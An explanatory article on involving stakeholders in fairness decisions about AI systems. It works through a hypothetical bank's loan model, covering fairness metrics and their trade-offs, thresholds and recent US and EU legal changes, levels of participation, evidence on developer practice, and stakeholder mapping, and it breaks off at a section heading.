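# Stakeholder engagement in AI ethics: eliciting diverse views and mapping what customers expect as fair

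## Stakeholders and the competing definitions of fairness

Stakeholder engagement in AI ethics means involving the people who shape an AI system, and the people it affects, in decisions about how the system should treat people. Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, what an insurance policy costs and which welfare claims to investigate. Each use rests on some idea of fair treatment, which usually comes from specialists. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, describe how AI experts ordinarily choose which characteristics to protect, which formula to measure fairness with and how large a gap to tolerate. Engagement opens those choices to other people. A bank that uses a model to score personal loan applications illustrates who those people are and why the formulas leave them something to decide.

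### Who has a stake in a loan decision

*Stakeholder Engagement Process*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, defines stakeholders broadly. They include people and groups whose interests or rights an organisation's decisions may affect, those with the power to influence the decisions, and those whose characteristics put them in a position of advantage or vulnerability.

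The bank's most obvious stakeholders are its customers, who include borrowers but also savers the model never scores. Decision subjects are the people the model does score, some of whom the bank turns down. A refused applicant may never become a customer, so a bank that listens only to its customers hears mostly from people it accepted. Affected non-users neither applied nor hold an account, such as the partner who shares the rent with a refused applicant or the employees of a small shop whose owner could not borrow.

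At a bank, data scientists build the lending model, loan officers explain its refusals, and the legal team answers for compliance with discrimination law. Outside the bank, regulators have no loan at stake but have considerable power over the model. Even the professionals disagree about fairness. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on loan decisions in which data scientists preferred to compare groups, while lending experts concentrated on individual applicants. A bank can therefore get conflicting answers even if it consults only its own staff.

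In *SAF*, Curto and Comim (2023) argue that the organisation behind a system is responsible for identifying its stakeholders. They consider the usual categories of race and gender too coarse for this. They want particular attention paid to groups vulnerable to discrimination, but would not limit the list to them, because members of dominant groups can also be legitimate stakeholders.

Engagement and market research can share techniques, but they have different purposes. A bank's market researchers want to know what people will buy, how much they will pay, and what would make them leave. They have little commercial reason to interview someone the bank has already refused. They may also miss resentment among the customers they interview, since people will put up with a practice they consider unfair if every other bank does the same. Engagement starts from what the organisation owes people,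 including those who will never bring in revenue, and gives them some influence over the decision. The Alan Turing Institute describes the purpose as amplifying the "participatory agency" of the people affected, and warns against exercises that amount to public relations.

### Outcomes, procedures and manners

An applicant refused by a bank may complain about different kinds of unfairness. If she says the bank turns down people of her age far more often than others, her complaint is about outcome fairness, meaning how decisions are distributed across people or groups. If she objects that the model used her postcode, or that nobody would review the refusal, her complaint is about procedural fairness. She may also complain that the letter made no sense to her and the call handler treated her as a nuisance. Researchers call this interactional fairness, meaning whether people understand the information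 they get and feel respected.

A bank can do well on one definition of fairness and badly on another. It could approve every age group at the same rate by using data that applicants think it has no right to use. It could also run a courteous process, with clear reasons and a right of appeal, and still approve some groups far more often than others.

Luo and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that researchers have proposed 109 metrics for outcome fairness, more than 20 of which are widely used, whereas procedural fairness has few standard metrics and interactional fairness is hard to measure. The eight metrics below, which Luo and colleagues built into the software for their 2025 study, cover most current ideas of outcome fairness.

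### Eight metrics, applied to one invented model

Six of the eight compare groups. The groups usually differ in a protected feature, a characteristic such as age, sex or race on which the law restricts discrimination. Sometimes they differ in a feature that researchers regard as sensitive in context, such as being a foreign worker.

A hypothetical loan model illustrates the metrics. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not. It therefore approves 72 + 2 = 74 applicants in group A and 45 + 5 = 50 in group B. In the formulas, Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, G is the applicant's group, and P(X | Z) is the probability of X among applicants for whom Z is true.

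Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the two groups have the same approval rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The model approves 74% of group A and 50% of group B, so it misses equal approval rates by 24 percentage points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to this metric. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one group. Second, where repayment rates differ between groups, the metric rules out even a perfect predictor. A model that made no mistakes would approve 80 people in group A and 50 in group B, a wider gap than the flawed model produces.

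Their own proposals bring repayment into the comparison. Equal opportunity holds when applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in either group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Here the figures are 72 out of 80 and 45 out of 50, or 90% in each case. Predictive equality is the same comparison among applicants who would not repay:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

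The model approves 2 out of 20 and 5 out of 50, or 10% in each case. Equalised odds holds when equal opportunity and predictive equality both hold, so the invented model satisfies it exactly. When they don't both hold, Luo and colleagues report the larger of the two gaps as the result.

Hardt and colleagues see a practical merit in equalised odds. A model that is accurate only for the majority does not satisfy it, so the burden of poor prediction moves from the disadvantaged group to the lender, who can reduce it by collecting better data. However, a lender observes repayment only for the people it lent to. For everyone it refused, Y is an estimate, and if that estimate is skewed against one group, all three metrics are too.

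The outcome test avoids much of that difficulty because it looks only at people the model approved. It holds when the same share of them repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

In group A, 72 of the 74 approved applicants repay, about 97%. In group B, 45 of 50 do, which is 90%. Group B seems to be treated unfairly if we compare approval rates. But the outcome test would lead us to suspect that the bank set a higher bar for group A, because its approved applicants repay more often.

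Conditional statistical parity compares approval rates among applicants who are alike in some "legitimate" feature L, one that people accept as a proper reason for a lending decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = B)

Suppose 90 applicants in group A and 50 in group B have a clean credit history, and in both groups the model approves 80% of those with a clean history and 20% of the rest. The totals are still 74 and 50, but conditional statistical parity holds perfectly. Whether this makes the bank's decisions fair depends on whether credit history is a legitimate factor. If group B has more missed payments because lenders used to charge its members more, conditioning on credit history does not correct for that disadvantage. Luo and colleagues offered their participants job, savings, employment and credit history as candidates for L, and someone could raise a similar concern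 about each.

All six metrics can also compare subgroups, such as women under 25 with men over 25. This catches unfairness that appears only when two characteristics are combined, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and some subgroups soon contain too few people to measure.

The remaining two metrics concern individuals. Consistency is the idea that similar people should get similar decisions. To calculate it, Luo and colleagues find the five applicants most similar to each person and compare the decisions:

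Consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − average of ŷ over the five nearest neighbours of i |

where n is the number of applicants and ŷᵢ is the decision on applicant i, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If the model approves someone and also approves four of her five neighbours, the difference is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and her own score is 0.8. The arithmetic is easy. The hard part is deciding what makes two applicants similar, because a different choice of features, or of how much each one weighs, produces different neighbours.

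Counterfactual fairness holds when a person would get the same decision in a world where he or she belonged to a different group. In the 2025 study the score is the share of applicants whose decision stays the same when the protected feature changes and everything else does not:

Counterfactual fairness = (1/N) Σ 1{ p(X, actual feature) = p(X, changed feature) }

where N is the number of applicants, p is the model's decision, X stands for the applicant's other details, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they do not. Measured this way, a model that never sees an applicant's sex scores 100% for sex automatically. That is less reassuring than it sounds. Hardt and colleagues dismiss the idea of simply ignoring protected features as ineffective, because other data often reveal them. A model can learn a great deal about who someone is from where she works and what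 she buys.

### Thresholds and the four-fifths ratio

Real models almost never hit a metric exactly, so somebody has to set a fairness threshold, the largest departure that still counts as fair. Two conventions are common, according to the 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues. One allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points between groups. The other applies to approval rates and requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one:

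P(Ŷ = 1 | G = lower group) ÷ P(Ŷ = 1 | G = higher group) ≥ 0.8

The invented model fails both conventions, with a gap of 24 points and a ratio of 50/74, or 0.68. In other cases the conventions conflict. Approval rates of 10% and 6% pass on the difference, at four points, but fail on the ratio, at 0.6. Rates of 95% and 80% pass on the ratio, at 0.84, but fail on the difference, at 15 points. For a product that most applicants don't get, the ratio is much stricter.

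The ratio comes from American employment rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. The rule covers employee selection, not lending. It is also a rough screen, because the same passage in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) adds that smaller differences may still amount to adverse impact where they are significant. Luo and colleagues therefore overstate the rule's authority when they write that US law makes 0.8 the point at which a system counts as fair enough.

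That authority has shrunk further in 2026. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the US executive branch, concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of employment discrimination law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces this law, has sent the White House a plan to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected final action on its interpretive parts of the guidelines for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

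Lending rules have moved the same way. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator of lenders, issued a rule that removed the "effects test", under which a credit practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise that kind of liability. The rule took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that four organisations are challenging it in court, with written arguments due to continue into January 2027. The 0.8 ratio is a convention from hiring, so a lender that adopts it today needs some other reason to think it is the right number.

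### What equal approval rates would cost

To raise its ratio of 0.68, the bank in the example could approve 74 people in group B, as it does in group A. Only 50 people in group B would repay, so even if the bank identified all of them, at least 24 of the approvals would go to people who would not repay, up from 5. A loan that someone cannot repay can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal. The bank could instead cut group A's approvals to 50, but it would then refuse at least 30 people in that group who would have repaid, up from 8. The table gives the best case for each policy, with group A's figure before group B's.

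| | Original model | Raise B to 74 | Cut A to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 74% / 50% | 74% / 74% | 50% / 50% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 90% / 90% | 90% / 100% | 62.5% / 90% |
| Approved, among those who would not | 10% / 10% | 10% / 48% | 0% / 10% |
| Repaying, among those approved | 97% / 90% | 97% / 68% | 100% / 90% |

Both changes achieve demographic parity and break equalised odds. Better modelling won't remove the conflict, and a little algebra shows why. Call the approval rate among people who would repay t, the approval rate among people who would not f, and the share of a group who would repay r. The group's overall approval rate is then tr + f(1 − r). If equalised odds holds, t and f are the same in both groups, and the difference between their approval rates comes to

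(t − f) × (r for group A − r for group B)

which in the example is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. It is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if t equals f, in which case the model cannot tell good risks from bad. The better the model gets at telling them apart, the wider the gap in approvals becomes.

Other pairs of metrics also conflict. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust an existing credit score until it satisfies equalised odds, but their method may need a different cut-off for each group and sometimes randomisation. If the cut-offs differ, changing an applicant's group can change the decision, which violates counterfactual fairness. Randomisation can also give two applicants with identical records different answers, which is hard to reconcile with consistency. Curto and Comim call the mathematical definitions of fairness "mutually incompatible". This is true of many of the pairs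 a lender would most like to combine, but not of every pair, since any decision rule that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equal opportunity.

So the bank has to choose, and its data do not answer some of the questions the choice depends on, such as whether it is worse to refuse someone who would have repaid or to lend to someone who cannot, and why only 50 people in group B would repay when 80 in group A would. Someone who takes those figures simply as facts about risk will probably find equalised odds fair, while someone who traces them to worse jobs and more expensive credit in the past may think the bank should absorb some of the cost of closing the gap. Curto and Comim connect such positions to rival theories of justice. Under one, which they draw from the philosopher John Rawls, a recruiting algorithm would give priority to applicants from worse-off areas. Under another, algorithms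 would discriminate positively in favour of vulnerable groups. They conclude that no single interpretation of fairness is universal.

Hardt and colleagues prove a related technical limit: tests that use only predictions, outcomes and group membership cannot distinguish between some situations that people might judge quite differently. For example, a model that relies on income and one that relies on a stand-in for race could, in principle, produce the same table of results.

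Choosing a metric or a threshold is therefore a value judgement. The bank's data scientists can calculate how much harm each option would do and to whom. Their training gives them no special authority on whether that harm is acceptable, and people without that training often prefer different metrics from the ones specialists use most. Opinions may not settle what is fair, but applicants will live with the refusals and the bad loans, which is a good reason to ask them before the bank decides.

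## Deciding what participants can change, and when to ask them

Asking applicants what is fair is only worthwhile if their answers could change something. When the bank starts asking, some decisions about its lending model will still be open, such as how large a gap in approvals to accept, while the bank or the law will already have settled others. Participants can reasonably expect to know beforehand which decisions are still open. When the bank's staff try to list the open and settled decisions, they may find that they disagree about which are which.

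### Writing a purpose statement

A purpose statement is a short document that an organisation writes before it recruits participants. It states which decisions are open, which are closed, who will decide, and how participants will hear the result. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet* (2025), which came out of work with staff at the UK Ministry of Justice, offers starting questions, including why the team wants to involve people and how those people can influence the results. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* has questions that are harder to answer vaguely, including who has final authority over changes to the product, whether participants can veto it, and how often they will hear what became of their feedback.

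The hypothetical bank might write something like this:

> We are thinking of replacing the model that scores applications for personal loans, and we want to know what applicants and others affected by our decisions consider fair. Four decisions are open: whether to replace the model at all, whether a new one may use postcodes, how large a difference in approval rates between groups we should accept, and whether a member of staff reviews a refusal when the applicant asks. Two constraints are fixed: we will follow discrimination and data protection law, and bad loans must stay under a limit that our board has set. We will show you the limit and the board's reasons. The credit risk committee will decide on 14 May. Your recommendations do not bind it, except that it will not use postcodes if most of you object. It will reply in writing to every recommendation it rejects. By 30 June we will send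 you the decision and the reasons by post, email or text message, whichever you prefer. We will write again a year after any launch with the approval figures.

An item belongs on the open list only if somebody at the bank can describe an answer from participants that would change what the bank does. If the committee would keep using postcodes however strongly people objected, because the postcodes improve the predictions too much to give up, they belong on the closed list.

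Decisions that are closed to participants can also settle the ones that are open to them, without anyone noticing. Out of 200 applicants, the invented model in the previous section approved 7 who would not repay. Suppose the board allows at most 15. Even if the bank could identify every good risk in group B, it could then approve at most 63 people there, 50 who would repay and 13 who would not, against 74 in group A. The gap would be 11 percentage points and the ratio 0.85. Unless the bank also refused more people in group A, it could meet the four-fifths convention but not the ten-point one. Participants asked to choose between those thresholds would be debating a question the board's limit had already settled. So before inviting anyone, the bank needs to check that its constraints leave more than one option.

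The *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) is a guide for AI developers by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and SocietyInside, who consulted more than 300 people and groups. It advises organisations to state constraints of this kind in advance, so that people can decide whether taking part is worthwhile. It also warns that an organisation can lose trust by offering too little as well as by raising false hopes. It recommends involving outsiders earlier still, through an advisory panel that helps define the purpose. This seems right to me in principle for any contested system, because whoever drafts the statement decides what is discussed.

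The statement also needs the agreement of whoever has authority over the decision, because a promise to drop postcodes is unlikely to mean much if nobody in charge of the model has agreed to it. Partnership on AI observes that research teams outside product development often know most about running an engagement but are less likely to have the authority to change a product. After a pilot with the social media platform Discord, ECNL and SocietyInside credited much of its success to backing from the chief legal officer and the senior director of policy, and to direct contact with the engineers who build the moderation models, though ECNL was judging its own pilot.

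Even the line about post, email or text message has a practical basis. In ECNL's other pilot, on Amsterdam's "scan bikes", an image recognition service for public spaces, some residents found WhatsApp and email easier to use than the city's existing channels.

### How much influence to offer

The bank's statement lets participants veto decisions about postcodes but only be heard on everything else. Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser on citizen participation in urban programmes, set out the best-known scale for such differences in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which has eight rungs. She did not count the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because officials used them to educate or "cure" the participants. She regarded the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. People had real power over the result only on the top three,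 which were partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

The Alan Turing Institute reduces the scale to four levels: inform, consult, partner and empower. It rates participants' agency as low for the first two, moderate for partnership and high for empowerment.

Informing means the bank tells applicants what the model does and which data it uses, without asking for their views. The bank learns nothing from applicants this way, but informing is inexpensive, can reach every applicant, and gives people the information they need before they can contribute. It is also the honest choice when a decision is no longer open to change.

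In a consultation, the bank asks for views but makes the decision itself. A survey can reach thousands of people, including many who would never sit on a panel, and the board, which has to answer to regulators, remains responsible for the decision. But the bank chooses the questions and can ignore the answers.

In a partnership, participants help set the agenda and share in the decision. A panel of applicants, debt advisers and bank staff might choose the fairness metric together. Its members have time to understand the trade-offs, and they can raise issues the bank left out, such as how it treats people who fall behind on payments. However, a panel is small, and its members may not be typical of the groups they come from. After several months of meetings, they may also start to adopt the bank's point of view.

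Control means that participants decide, as they do on postcodes in the example. It is the only level at which their influence doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. It gives the decision to people who bear some of its consequences, but other borrowers may pay higher rates because of the panel's choice, and the bank remains legally responsible for it. Arnstein listed objections to citizen control, including that it is costly and inefficient, but she did not consider them decisive.

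The Turing booklet pairs each level with methods, listing focus groups under partnership and citizens' juries under empowerment. This could mislead a team in a hurry, because the level depends on what the organisation has committed to do with participants' answers. If the bank asks a focus group questions and then decides alone, it has only consulted them. The same is true of a citizens' jury whose verdict the bank is free to decline.

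The case for sharing power with participants is stronger where the harm is serious, the participants would bear most of it, and the bank has a financial interest in one of the answers. The use of postcodes arguably meets all three conditions. Few applicants, however, want to co-govern the wording of a refusal letter, and a quick consultation with people who have received one would probably improve it. Arnstein's image of a ladder suggests that more participation is always better, but following it would require a bank to set up elaborate processes for small questions.

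### Before commissioning, during design or after launch

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem of timing. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee its effects well, but expensive to change by the time those effects are plain.

Before the bank commissions a model, it can ask whether people want automated scoring for these loans at all, and what information they would never accept as a reason for refusal. ECNL and SocietyInside want developers to establish whether a system is needed before designing it, and not to assume that the solution must be technical. They describe early involvement as perhaps the most important lesson of the Discord pilot, because ECNL's advice could influence several products while they were still ideas. They also acknowledge that there is less to show people at that stage. An applicant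 may accept a model using her spending records, then change her mind once she sees which purchases lowered her score.

During design, the bank can give participants real choices. For example, it can run two versions of the model on past applications and show how many people in each group each version would have refused. Participants can also question the data. ECNL and SocietyInside cite risk assessments for air passengers that include the distance from home to the airport, which can indirectly reveal a traveller's ethnic or economic background. Someone who lives in an affected neighbourhood may spot such a proxy faster than a data scientist. By this stage, though, the bank has a budget, a supplier and a launch date, so a participant who doubts the whole idea is likely to hear that it is too late.

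After launch, people can talk about refusals they have received, and problems appear that nobody predicted. The drawback of waiting until then is that the model has already harmed some of them. But lenders rebuild their scoring models from time to time, so what people say about one model can come in time to influence the next.

"Do not build it" is a possible answer only if the bank asks before it signs a contract, or keeps the right to withdraw. Partnership on AI asks whether participants can stop a company from building or deploying a product without their consent. Few companies will agree to that, but the bank could make a weaker commitment by stating in advance what would make it stop, for example if most refused applicants on the panel still opposed the model after seeing the test results. Organisations do sometimes stop late, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, a model for screening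 welfare applications. When an organisation rents a general-purpose model from a technology company, the main thing local participants can influence may be whether the organisation uses it at all.

Participants also need to know what would happen if the bank dropped the model. Loan officers or an older scoring system would go on making the decisions, and they might treat some groups worse than the model would. A fair question compares the new model with that alternative.

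### What developers do in practice

Most of the advice on timing and influence comes from organisations that promote engagement. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares such advice with what AI developers report doing.

They first analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups. They left out guidance from private companies, whose commercial interests might have blurred the comparison. The documents attribute five main benefits to involving stakeholders:

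- shifting decision-making power towards the communities that AI affects (26 of the 29 organisations)
- understanding the social setting in which a system will operate (26)
- anticipating risks better (22)
- increasing public understanding and trust (16)
- letting outsiders scrutinise and monitor systems (15)

The counts measure how widely organisations endorse each benefit. They are not evidence that engagement delivers it.

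Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about whom a system was likely to affect and whom its developers had involved. Most of the practitioners' answers concerned one system they had worked on. The researchers also interviewed ten of the practitioners for about an hour each. The last column of the table shows the study's percentages converted back into numbers of practitioners.

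| Group | Expected the system to affect this group | Involved this group | Involved it, among those who expected an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end-users | 75% | 58% | 60 of 97 |
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% | 6 of 42 |
| General public | 28% | 4% | 3 of 37 |

Of the 37 practitioners who thought their system would affect the public, three had involved the public in any way. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that involvement was independent of impact. That conclusion is too strong, and the low rates of involvement are better supported. Developers involved the public in 8% of cases where they expected an effect and 2% where they did not, and with so few cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

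The practitioners' most common reasons for engaging stakeholders were to understand their needs (58%) and concerns (52%), make the system more usable (48%) and fit customers' expectations (41%). Only 14% wanted to increase public trust, and only 11% wanted to give agency to the people their system affected, although nearly all the guidance promotes that benefit. Legal requirements motivated 28%, but those practitioners ranked them as their second most important reason.

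Involvement also tended to come late. The usual methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which begin once there is something to test. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most work with outsiders happened at later stages. No interviewee had worked out a system's objectives with its users or with affected non-users. Management or a client had usually set the objective, and only three interviewees had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

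Building on existing user research is a popular shortcut, but user research of the kind Kallina and colleagues found starts late and reaches mainly users. A bank that relied on it would miss the same people it misses now. Lindsey Andersen of the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, whom ECNL and SocietyInside quote in their framework, suggests this approach because, she says, product development moves too fast for separate consultations.

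Money and careers were also obstacles. Eight interviewees saw potential conflicts between commercial interests and what stakeholders might say, and seven saw conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management responded only to the prospect of bad publicity. The interviewee also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". In the survey, 23% named their company's attitude as a barrier.

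These findings come from a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach. Ninety-nine of the 130 came through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. It had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers screened by related skills and by what people said about themselves. The rest came through the researchers' online networks. Most respondents were men living in Europe, and the most common industries were technology, information and scientific services, so the figures give only indirect evidence about banks. Kallina and colleagues suspect that the study attracted people interested in stakeholder involvement, which would make ordinary practice worse than their results. That is plausible, but the 4% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole industry. The interviews are better evidence of how engagement gets squeezed out than of how often it happens.

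### Participation-washing and the case for limited consultation

When an organisation has already made the important decisions, asking people for their views and then advertising that it asked may be worse than not asking. Critics call this participation-washing, which means consulting people to make a decision look legitimate while giving them no influence over it.

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Sloane, Moss and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation, and Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues summarise the distinction in *Participatory AI* (2025). Participation as work includes the labelling and correcting that ordinary people do, often without pay or credit, to make a system perform better. Participation as consultation consists of occasional requests for opinions, and participation as justice involves lasting relationships in which communities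 gain power. Sloane and colleagues object that companies take the work and the opinions and describe the result as empowerment. A bank would fit this description if it collected applicants' stories and used them to reduce complaints but left its refusals unchanged.

Birhane and colleagues argue in *Power to the People?* (2022) that the people an AI system affects most should be at the centre of its development. Elmqvist and colleagues object that the paper offers few concrete methods. Corbett and colleagues (2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent academic projects and found that most informed or consulted people, and few shared power. Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research articles and also found that most projects gave participants no influence over the core objectives. The academics running these projects face less commercial pressure than a bank does, so profit can't fully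 explain the pattern. Deadlines, habit and a reluctance to give up control probably matter too.

Some of the advice in favour of engagement supports the critics' argument. Partnership on AI lists good publicity, which it calls "an easy win", among the reasons a company might engage the public. It does so to help staff persuade their managers, which is understandable. But a manager who agrees for that reason can get the publicity from a press release, even if participants change nothing.

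Limited consultation can be legitimate if the organisation states the limits. If a bank tells an applicant that only its refusal letter is open for discussion, she can decide whether that is worth an hour of her time. If the bank then rewrites the letter and claims nothing more, it has not deceived her. Requiring organisations to share decision-making power in every consultation might also lead them to consult nobody, and applicants would keep receiving letters they can't understand.

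Being open about the limits of a consultation answers the charge of deception better than it answers the others. A bank can state its limits openly and still close every decision that affects its profits. It can also take useful ideas from people without paying them. The bank should therefore explain why each closed decision is closed, and pay people for their time. Afterwards, it should describe the exercise as modestly as it did in the invitation. Under those conditions a narrow consultation seems defensible, but it gives the bank no grounds for saying that the community approved its model.

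### What law and standards require

Kallina and colleagues think legal pressure could change practice because practitioners take compliance seriously. They propose a compulsory assessment at the start of development, which would require much more than current law does. An organisation would have to report how it agreed the system's objective with the communities the system will affect.

The strongest duty to consult is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in ways that pose a high risk to people's rights, such as extensive automated evaluation that decides who gets a loan. Under Article 35(9), it must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, "where appropriate" and without compromising commercial interests, public interests or security. Guidelines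 from European data protection authorities in 2017 narrow this discretion a little, because an organisation should record its reasons if it decides not to ask or goes ahead against the views it received. The duty covers loan applicants but generally not a partner who shares an applicant's rent, because the bank does not process the partner's data.

The EU AI Act also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page, these are public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain other systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. A bank that uses a model to assess creditworthiness must therefore identify the groups the model is likely to affect and the harms they may suffer, but it does not have to speak to them. Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at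 Lund University, notes that critics have faulted the Act for not requiring meaningful engagement.

The Act comes closest to requesting stakeholder engagement in its preamble. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96* page, organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of the groups likely to be affected. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, however, calls stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments.

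Amendments in July 2026 did not close this gap. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an organisation may refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, where that already meets an obligation under Article 27. The EU's AI Office must also supply a template questionnaire. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns that the cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks. The concern is reasonable, although the data protection assessment is also the one that includes a duty to seek people's views. A conscientious bank could run one consultation for both assessments and include people whose data it does not hold, but the amended article does not require it to.

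The amendments also postponed the rules, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. A model already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a bank that launches a model in November 2027 could avoid the assessment for years.

The UK's Consumer Duty has applied to financial products on sale since July 2023. Under the duty, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, monitor those outcomes, and look for groups of customers who fare worse than others. Firms must also test important communications where appropriate. A lender may well need to talk to customers to do this, but the duty gives customers no say over which fairness metric the lender uses or whether it uses a model at all.

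ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives voluntary guidance on impact assessments for AI systems. It advises organisations to consider effects on individuals, groups and society, and to identify the people with an interest in the system. A bank could follow this guidance and still make every decision itself.

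## Choosing and recruiting the people to ask

Before the bank asks anyone about its lending model, it has to work out whom the model affects. Organisations usually do this through stakeholder mapping, which means listing everyone with a stake and then deciding whom to involve. Staff normally draw the first map at their desks, so it tends to contain the people they already deal with.

### Listing and rating the groups

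*AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, sets out the mapping in steps. The booklet the institute produced with Ministry of Justice staff gives a shorter version of the same process.

The team first describes the system, the setting in which it will operate and the data it uses. It then lists everyone who might influence the system or be affected by it. The workbook suggests considering the nine characteristics protected by the UK's Equality Act 2010, along with "vulnerability factors", other circumstances that could expose someone to harm. For a lender, these factors might include an irregular income, recent arrival in the country, or debts a former partner ran up in the applicant's name.

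The list of stakeholders needs to be specific. In the workbook's practice case, a council wants a model to find sites for new homes. Hayley, an invented resident, is waiting to move out of an overcrowded flat. Her autistic son attends a specialist school nearby. The model might get the family a bigger home sooner, or it might choose sites far from any such school. A team that listed only "people on the housing register" would see the benefit of faster housing but miss the risk to her son's schooling.

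Next, the team rates each group. The Ministry of Justice booklet has separate questions about which groups the system will affect most, which have the greatest needs, whose rights are at stake, and who has the most and least power. Keeping the ratings separate matters because the people with the most to lose often have the least power. The bank's map might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Group | Power over the model | Interest shown so far | Impact on them | Vulnerability |
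|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | High | High | Low | Low |
| Debt advice charities | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Savers | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Approved borrowers | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Refused applicants | Low | Low | High | High |
| Partners who share their rent | Low | Low | Medium | High |

The workbook's exercise prioritizes groups that face the largest effects, are most vulnerable to severe harm, and have little influence over the project. Refused applicants would rank first, and their lack of influence is a reason for the bank to try harder to reach them.

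### Why a power-and-interest grid ranks refused applicants last

Many organisations use a simpler tool, a grid with power or influence on one axis and interest on the other. North East and North Cumbria ICB's *ICB stakeholder mapping guide*, written for part of the English health service, recommends working closely with stakeholders who score high on both. It recommends only monitoring those who score low on both, while staying alert to any requests from them for more involvement. In another health-service grid, in West of England AHSN's *Communication and stakeholder engagement*, stakeholders in the low-power "monitor" group "may be ignored if time and resources are stretched". The format remains in use, for example in Public Health Wales' *Stakeholder analysis and checklist Template* (2025).

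The bank's ratings put refused applicants in the same corner of the grid as savers, who have almost nothing at stake, because the grid doesn't measure impact. The applicants' low rating for interest is also misleading, since they may not know that a model scored them. Reed, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing who is relevant to engage in environmental decision-making processes by interests*, list other reasons why people with a lot at stake can seem uninterested, including distance from decision-makers and alienating language. Waiting for such people to ask for more involvement is unlikely to work.

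The grid is still a reasonable way to find out who could block a project. A University of Birmingham guide to managing change recommends it for understanding the politics of a change in social care, but warns that the grid could lead staff to neglect the people the change affects most.

Reed and colleagues add impact as a third rating, which covers benefits as well as harms. Under their framework, an organisation can leave out only groups that have no interest, have no influence and would not be affected. The bank could therefore skip the savers but not the refused applicants. Reed and colleagues cite a review by Bendtsen and colleagues (2021) in which only 44% of stakeholder analyses considered marginalised groups. Their case study, on restoring wetlands and peatlands in Scotland, illustrates how to apply the framework but doesn't test whether the resulting decisions are fairer.

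### Looking for missing groups

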